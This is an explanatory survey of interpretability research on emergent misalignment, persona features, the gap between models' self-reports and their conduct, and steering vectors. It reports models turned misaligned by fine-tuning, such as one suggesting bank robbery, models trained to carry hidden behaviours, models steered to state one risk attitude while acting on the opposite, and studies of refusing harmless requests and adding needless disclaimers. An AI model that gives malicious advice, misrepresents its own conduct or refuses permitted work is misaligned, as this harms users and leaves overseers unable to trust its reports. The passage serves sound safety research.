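In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after being fine-tuned on code with security flaws, which they called emergent misalignment. Because such narrow training affected behaviour so widely, the different kinds of bad behaviour may have a common cause inside the model. Soligo and colleagues reported the same year that separately fine-tuned models shared a direction in their activations for this misalignment.

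In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. For instance, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

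Wang and colleagues named one of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. How much its activity rose distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They suggest that the original model had already learned to imitate such characters from its training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this imitation because imitating such a character makes the bad advice more probable, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too.

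This is strong evidence for an internal basis shared across many situations. But all the models in this comparison started as the same GPT-4o, so the feature's recurrence does not show that separately trained networks would develop it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. In four open-weight models, misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

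The term "misalignment" also seems to group together behaviours with partly different causes. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad examples misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

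A model's internal basis can also shift while its behaviour still looks constant. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the tests found no misalignment at that point. For health advice, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad, and for code only at 75 per cent.

### Questionnaires and conduct

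Psychologists often study people's traits with questionnaires, and researchers have tried this with language models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' answers formed coherent personality profiles, but the profiles did not predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks.

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so expecting them to do so in models is a demanding test. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a game of risk. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these intentions correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, flattery and honesty, similar to the figure in people. For broad traits, the correlation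 was close to zero. In a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

In separate conversations, the link remained for implicit bias and honesty but not for flattery, which depended heavily on the immediate context. The earlier agreement about flattery may have arisen because the model's own answers were still in the text it was continuing.

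These correlations compare each model with itself under 54 slightly different settings. A correlation near zero shows that the model's statements don't predict when it will flatter more or less. It does not rule out a stable trait, because a model that flattered every user equally would have no variation to predict.

Questionnaires designed for people may also contain the wrong questions for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave them to each model 30 times. The answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The main exception was wordiness, at 0.40. A model's description of itself can therefore be stable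 but have little connection to the behaviour it describes. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by carrying the 1, which did not match its internal computation.

A model's conduct can have an internal basis even when it doesn't match the model's statements. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) examined this in four open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They computed steering directions in several ways and applied each one both while a model answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices. Directions based on descriptions of traits changed the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but never changed the choices more than random directions did. Directions based on the models' own choices changed the choices in all 16 comparisons, but left the questionnaire answers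 within the range that random directions produced.

By combining two directions, the researchers made models report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Risk-taking therefore has at least two largely separate internal bases, one for talking about risk and one for taking it, even though it looks like one trait. So researchers who compute a direction from descriptions of a trait also have to test it on conduct, as Lu and colleagues did with harmful requests.

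### Directions that work backwards

A direction that changes behaviour as intended on average may not do so on every input. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, for many of the behaviours it tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared seven kinds of prompt for computing the vectors. All seven worked on average, but each produced vectors that shifted the scores of possible answers in the wrong direction for between 29 and 43 per cent of test examples. The share varied by behaviour, from 3 to 50 per cent. These shifts did not always change the answer, but their frequency with all seven kinds of prompt suggests that bad wording is not the only cause.

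Vectors from different kinds of prompt had similar average effects but often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. As with circuits, researchers can find one of several directions that work and mistake it for the only one.

An average can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose a trait changes the activations by (4, 0) on one prompt and by (−2, 0) on another. The average change is (1, 0), which is in the opposite direction to the change on the second prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering is more reliable when the changes on individual examples point in similar directions. Researchers can measure this similarity before they steer, and it is a better sign of a single internal basis than the average effect. By this standard, probably only some traits have a single internal basis.

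### What fine-tuning changes

If fine-tuning can give a model a new character within a few thousand examples, it probably does not build the mechanisms for that character from scratch. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, in models that included some with emergent misalignment and others deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits the idea that misaligned models revive characters they had already learned. This reuse also makes interpreting neurons useful in practice, since neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

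Two other models show similar continuity. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured how important each neuron was before and after each stage of training after pretraining. The largest change came in the first stage, when the models learned from example responses. Even then, the median correlation between old and new importance was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. In later stages it stayed above 0.99.

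Fine-tuning does cause some reorganisation. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tried to predict the circuits of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model. Circuits found in the original weights predicted them less accurately than circuits from a method that anticipates how fine-tuning will change those weights. The two findings are compatible if neurons keep their functions while the model combines them differently.

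A model's behaviour can also change while the underlying knowledge remains. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with a small number of examples of either secure code or correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that examples from another field mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

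Experiments on narrow fine-tuning may make traits look more unified than they usually are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding this shift to the activations makes the model produce text like its fine-tuning data. An ordinary chatbot's long and varied training may not produce such an obvious shift. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

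### From a direction to an explanation

A direction in a model's activations can track a trait closely without producing it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models accepted 41 to 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. The outputs of probes that predict from the activations whether a statement is true shifted in the same way, as if the models had changed their beliefs. But when Ghosh removed the directions that the probes used, the effect of the role shrank by no more than 13 per cent. Other components may have compensated for the removal, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Still, a lie detector based on these probes would measure something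 that the answers hardly depend on.

Steering provides the causal evidence that probes lack, but it can also mislead. Hewitt trained a single vector to produce four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it was applied. An experimenter who had tried only one strength could have named the vector after whichever task appeared. One could object that an average over real responses is more likely than a trained vector to match something the network uses. Hewitt sees no reason to consider averages more natural, and points out that trained vectors often steer better.

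From the pragmatic stance, a direction that reliably reduces harm is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But to explain flattery, researchers would also have to find out what in a conversation moves the activations along that direction, and how later layers turn the movement into praise for a bad poem. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how persona features lead to behaviour, and that improving it may require studying circuits.
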